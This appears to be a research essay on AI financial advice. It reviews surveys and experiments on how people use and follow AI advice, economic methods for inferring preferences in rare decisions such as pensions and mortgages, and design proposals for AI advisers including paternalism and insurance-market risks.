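*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. The figure was about a quarter for Generation Z and millennials but 7% for baby boomers, the generation now deciding how to draw a pension. Of all adults, 3% trusted AI's financial expertise "a great deal". Choukhmane and colleagues found much wider use: 48% of their online sample had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months, most often about saving and investing. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* cites a survey by eHealth, an insurance marketplace, in which about a third of insured Americans had used AI to understand health cover. More than 90% of those users trusted what it told them.

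People follow AI advice only part of the way. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean workers invested an imaginary pension pot, with a real bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations at random, one much riskier than the other. 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation they saw, typically about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. A short explanation made no detectable difference. The recommendations came from 2024 models and took no account of the individual, so the riskier one must have suited some participants better than others, but who saw it was random.

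People can like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, and some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the other person's changed how much they gave. But giving to charity is a matter of values, and people may be more open to advice when they lack knowledge, such as how a mortgage works.

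Surveys about the results of AI financial advice are mixed, and they miss losses that people didn't notice. Moneywise reports that nearly 80% of people who had asked an AI tool for financial advice told Intuit Credit Karma that it had improved their finances. Credit Karma also found that 52% of those who had acted on such advice said they had made a mistake. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice.

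Even a flawed adviser could improve on what people do alone. Sixty percent of the American borrowers whose bank offered them a cheaper loan with no fees were still paying the old rate months later. If those 60% had asked a chatbot that recommended the new loan only two times in three, and a third of those who got that recommendation had followed it, about 22% of them would have switched. The median saving was $12,900. But mortgage rates are now above 7%, so the same chatbot would give many homeowners bad advice.

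## What better evidence of preferences is there for rare decisions?

Neither people's choices nor their ratings of advice reliably show which mortgage or pension would suit them, so an adviser needs other evidence. Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to infer welfare-relevant preferences without assuming that people choose well. They consider none ideal and recommend combining them. Some of these methods work much better than others for decisions people make only once or twice.

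### Six approaches

| Approach | What the observer does | For a decision people make once or twice |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Models both what people want and how they go wrong | Possible, but the answer depends heavily on the model |
| Active decisions | Removes the default, so that everyone has to choose | Works the first time, but removes only inertia |
| Asymptotic choice | Gives more weight to experienced people | Hardly anyone is experienced |
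| Aggregated choices | Averages over many people | Removes noise but not shared bias |
| Self-reports | Asks people what they want and how sure they are | Needs no practice, but people may not know |
| Informed preferences | Gives more weight to experts and trained consumers | Needs no practice, but few people have training and some experts have something to sell |

Structural estimation also needs a rule about which parts of the model count as a person's interests. An economist might estimate both how much savers dislike risk and how impatient they are, but count only the dislike of risk as part of their interests. Making this choice forces her to state her assumptions, but a wrong model can still give absurd results. The Danish refinancing study, for example, estimated an enormous dislike of paperwork before it allowed for inattention.

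Preferences are easier to infer from active decisions, in which people must choose for themselves instead of being given a default. One firm gave new employees 30 days to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan, and about 95% answered. Enrolment was between the usual rates for opt-in and opt-out plans, slightly closer to opt-out. But requiring employees to choose doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that annuities are a swindle.

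Few people have much experience with rare decisions. Fewer than 2% of the Americans in the study of refinancing mistakes refinanced a second time, and they may not have been typical. An 85-year-old knows a lot about living on a pension, but she has tried only the one she chose. Asking people her age also makes annuities look better than they are, because it leaves out buyers who died early, say at 68.

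Averaging helps only if people's errors cancel out. Suppose a group of similar retirees should each put 40% of their savings into an annuity. Each one's choice is off by a random amount, typically 10 percentage points, and a shared bias lowers every choice by 15 points. The average choice of 100 retirees will be about 25%, give or take 1 point, and the average of 10,000 will still be about 25%, give or take 0.1 points. An average also hides differences between people. If half the retirees should put in 10% and the other half 70%, the average of 40% suits none of them. Beshears and colleagues therefore think averages can be useful as defaults or as information about what other people do, but they reject forcing everyone to follow the average.

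Self-reports can reveal preferences that people haven't acted on because of inertia. At one company, two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues also suggest trusting people's choices more when they feel confident, since investors who picked cheap index funds were more confident than those who picked expensive ones. But confidence seems a poor guide to rare decisions, since the students in Nairobi were generally sure of their answers even when many of them were wrong.

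### Asking about goals instead of products

Savings records can't show whether a retiree is keeping her money for care or for her children. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues therefore wrote survey questions about imaginary situations in which the two goals compete (*Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, 2020).

In their model, the value of spending an amount c on care is

θ^(-γ) × (c + κ)^(1 - γ) / (1 - γ)

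A bequest of b has a value of the same form, with its own θ and κ. A higher θ makes each dollar less valuable, and a higher κ makes that use of money more of a luxury. Someone who divides a fixed sum between the two as well as she can will make the last dollar equally valuable in both:

θ_care × (c + κ_care) = θ_bequest × (b + κ_bequest)

Her risk aversion, γ, has dropped out, so the answer doesn't depend on how cautious she is. Suppose she would spend $80,000 on care out of $100,000, and $130,000 out of $200,000. She splits the extra $100,000 evenly between care and a bequest, so the two θs are equal. Either answer then gives κ_bequest - κ_care = $60,000, meaning she would spend the first $60,000 on care and split the rest evenly. Her savings record would show only the total she saved for both.

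Ameriks and colleagues applied their method to 1,241 single customers of Vanguard, an investment company that supported the survey. At every level of spending, they valued an extra dollar more for care than as a bequest. Yet the two motives contributed about equally to saving late in life, presumably in part because everyone dies but only a third to a half of older Americans spend time in a nursing home. Estimates from savings data alone also suggested that care was important, but they were much less precise.

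Few people buy long-term care insurance, and other economists had inferred from this that people strongly want to leave bequests and place little value on having money when they need care. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the policies on sale may be poor. A woman can badly want good care at 90 and still be right to refuse a bad policy, so an observer who looks only at what she buys will mistake her low opinion of the policy for a lack of interest in care.

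The answers are hypothetical, and the respondents were well off, with median financial wealth of $527,600. The questions can also leave out one of people's goals. *Long Term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance* reports that people who had given money to their family wanted less insurance and fewer annuities than a model based on such questions predicted. These people may prefer to help relatives during their own lifetime. "Care" may also be too broad a category, since Achou, De Donder and colleagues (2023), in *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, found that people value extra money significantly more when they receive care at home.

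### Choices after a clear comparison

Another approach is to show people what each option would cost them before they choose. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2011) followed 406 Medicare members in Wisconsin who were choosing drug plans. Some received a letter showing how much they could save, along with the cost of every plan for their own drugs, and the rest formed a comparison group. The letter cut recipients' predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year, including those who kept the same plan.

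Recipients also responded more strongly to price. Kling and colleagues estimate that making a plan 25% cheaper raised the chance that someone chose it from 2.5% to 7% among recipients, but only to 4% in the comparison group. On the scale of the logit choice rule, the recipients' response was about twice as large. The letter may have increased their choice precision, or, because it was about costs, it may have made them care more about costs.

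A later survey gives some support to the first explanation. Kling and colleagues showed people their own plan beside another, without names, and asked which they preferred. Among people who had switched plans, 61% of the comparison group did not pick their new plan over their old one, compared with 16% of letter recipients. These groups were small, and hiding the names kept people from considering how much they trusted each insurer. The study was also too small to rule out slightly worse service from the cheaper plans.

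Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tried to separate the two explanations with a trial of 1,185 Medicare members in California. One group got general information about comparing drug plans. A second got an online tool that showed each plan's quality rating and expected cost for the member's own drugs. A third got the same tool with a score for each plan and the label "recommended for you" on the top three. The score combined the cost and quality rating already on the screen, and both versions listed the plans in the same order.

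Among people given general information, 28% switched plans. The tool without scores raised this by 1 percentage point, and the tool with scores raised it by 8. The tool with scores also reduced expected costs by a further $94 on average. The difference in switching between the two tools could be due to chance. Since the score added no facts about the plans, Bundorf and colleagues conclude that it also changed how people valued cost and quality, but it may just have saved people the trouble of combining the two.

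A choice that follows an algorithm's recommendation is evidence of the recommendation as well as of the person's preferences. If developers train an AI system on what people choose after hearing its advice, the system will partly learn to repeat that advice. Bundorf and colleagues also warn against learning from what "consumers like you" chose, because this would repeat those consumers' mistakes.

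Developers who study only the users of such a tool will also have a biased sample. Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 people, but only 4% took part, and those whose choices the tool would probably have changed most were the least likely to sign up.

### Letting a coin decide

Better-informed choices still don't show whether people end up better off. Comparing people who made a major change with those who didn't is not enough, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, addressed this with a website that tossed a virtual coin for undecided people. Over about a year from January 2013, it produced 22,511 usable tosses on decisions ranging from dyeing their hair to quitting a job. Heads usually meant making the change. Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later.

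Because the coin was random, people who got heads were like those who got tails on average. If the coin affected their happiness only through what they did, then

effect of a change = (happiness after heads - happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads - share who changed after tails)

For ten decisions that outside raters considered important, getting heads in the coin toss raised the share of people who made the change by about 11 percentage points. Making the change raised happiness six months later by an estimated 2.2 points on a 10-point scale (margin of error 0.9 to 3.4). Average happiness differed by only about 0.24 points between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails, because the toss changed few people's decisions. Levitt found no clear effect on happiness after two months, or for less important decisions.

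If the participants had been choosing between equally good options, changing would not have made them happier on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If so, an observer who interprets their hesitation as a preference for staying put would underestimate how much they could gain from changing.

The participants were unusual, though. Most came through media connected with Freakonomics, Levitt's popular books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. The estimate also covers only people willing to let a coin toss influence their decision. Many didn't answer the surveys, and those who had followed the coin toss were more likely to answer. Levitt calculates that this could account for 25% to 30% of the toss's apparent effect on important decisions at six months. For important decisions, he found no sign that happy people answered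 more often after heads and unhappy people after tails, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness estimate.

People may also have convinced themselves that they had done the right thing. Friends they had named in advance gave similar reports of how much happier those who made a change were, but too few friends replied to test the effect of the coin itself. Some individual estimates are hard to believe, such as the 5.2 points that quitting a job supposedly added when the average participant was already near 7.

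The study also has very little data on financial decisions. Only 120 tosses were about whether to retire, and Levitt left out the 295 about renting or buying a home because neither choice was clearly the status quo. Six months would also be too soon to judge a pension, and an expensive mortgage can cost someone thousands of dollars without making her noticeably unhappier.

### Design choices for AI systems

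These methods suggest several changes to how AI systems learn from people. Researchers have tested parts of them, mostly in simpler settings than choosing a mortgage or a pension.

| Design choice | Closest test | Proposal for rare decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Let choice precision and bias vary | Horter and colleagues (2026) adjusted β for each comparison, using quiz questions and simulated raters | Set both according to people's experience and the feedback they get |
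| Ask about goals separately from products | Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) tested an adviser that asked people about an investor's aims | Score pension advice against the goals a person has stated |
| Show consequences before asking for a judgement | Liang and colleagues (2025) used simulated results of shopping decisions | Show raters many possible retirements, including the bad ones |
| Stay uncertain, or ask | Bakshi and colleagues (2026) had advisers confirm an answer about risk in a scripted test | Let raters say they can't tell, and keep those answers in the training data |

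Estimating precision and bias requires some cases where the better option is known, and dominated options provide them. Let d be how many dollars a year the better plan saves, and B the pull towards the worse plan, also in dollars. The logit rule then gives

ln(share who pick the better plan / share who pick the worse) = β × (d - B)

Suppose 40% of people pick the better plan when it saves them $100, and 60% do when it saves them $500. The left-hand side is -0.405 in the first case and 0.405 in the second, so β is about 0.002 per dollar and B is $300. People choose as if the worse plan were $300 better than it is. A developer could correct for this bias in similar choices where nobody knows the right answer, but the correction may not work for other products. Alcoa's employees, for example, seemed to misjudge their medical and dental bills in opposite directions.

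Asking about goals can backfire if the adviser misunderstands the answers, as sometimes happened in the test by Takayanagi and colleagues. But a good question can also be worth a lot. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a retiree doesn't want to leave a bequest. If it is right, an annuity would make her $20,000 better off, and if it is wrong, $30,000 worse off. Recommending the annuity without asking is worth 0.7 × $20,000 - 0.3 × $30,000 = $5,000 on average. If the system asks first and recommends the annuity only if she doesn't want to leave a bequest, its advice is worth 0.7 × $20,000 = $14,000 on average. The question adds $9,000, assuming she knows the answer.

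### The risk of paternalism

An AI system that sets aside some of a person's choices as mistakes could end up imposing its developers' idea of a good life. Beshears and colleagues share this worry about governments, and would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to pick one. But they point out that a doctor can advise patients who remain free to ignore the advice. They would let governments give non-binding advice when different measures of people's interests tend to agree, but they think governments should withdraw when the measures conflict.

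An AI adviser could follow the same rule. It could recommend leaving a dominated health plan, since the arithmetic and most people's informed choices both favour leaving. For most annuity decisions, it should explain the options and ask about the person's goals, but recommend an option only if the answers clearly favour it.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, different measures can agree because they share an error. Leading finance books left out the value of waiting to refinance, so an expert and a well-read borrower might both favor refinancing too early. Second, people may go along with a choice they are free to refuse. Beshears and colleagues count a default with an opt-out as advice, even though defaults strongly affect how many people join a retirement plan. When a decision is hard to reverse, it seems safer for an AI adviser to wait for a clear yes than to act unless someone objects.

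### When better choices harm a market

Good advice for each customer can make an insurance market worse. In the earlier example, an annuity costs the insurer $15,000 for retirees who will live 15 more years and $25,000 for those who will live 25. If nobody knows which group they are in, everyone may be happy to pay $20,000. An adviser that could predict each person's lifespan would tell the shorter-lived group not to buy. The insurer would then have to charge $25,000, and the people who followed that advice would lose their protection against living longer than predicted.

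*Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn, 2015) studies this problem in health insurance. Better information helps people find plans that suit them, but it can also tie what they will pay more closely to what they cost the insurer. In a model based on data from a large firm, policies that helped people choose better made the market unravel almost completely and reduced overall welfare. A developer who tests advice on one user at a time would miss this effect.

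Regulators can limit the damage with risk-adjustment transfers, which compensate insurers for covering sicker customers. Handel and colleagues found that these transfers substantially reduced the harm from better-informed choice, but had little effect when people remained poorly informed.
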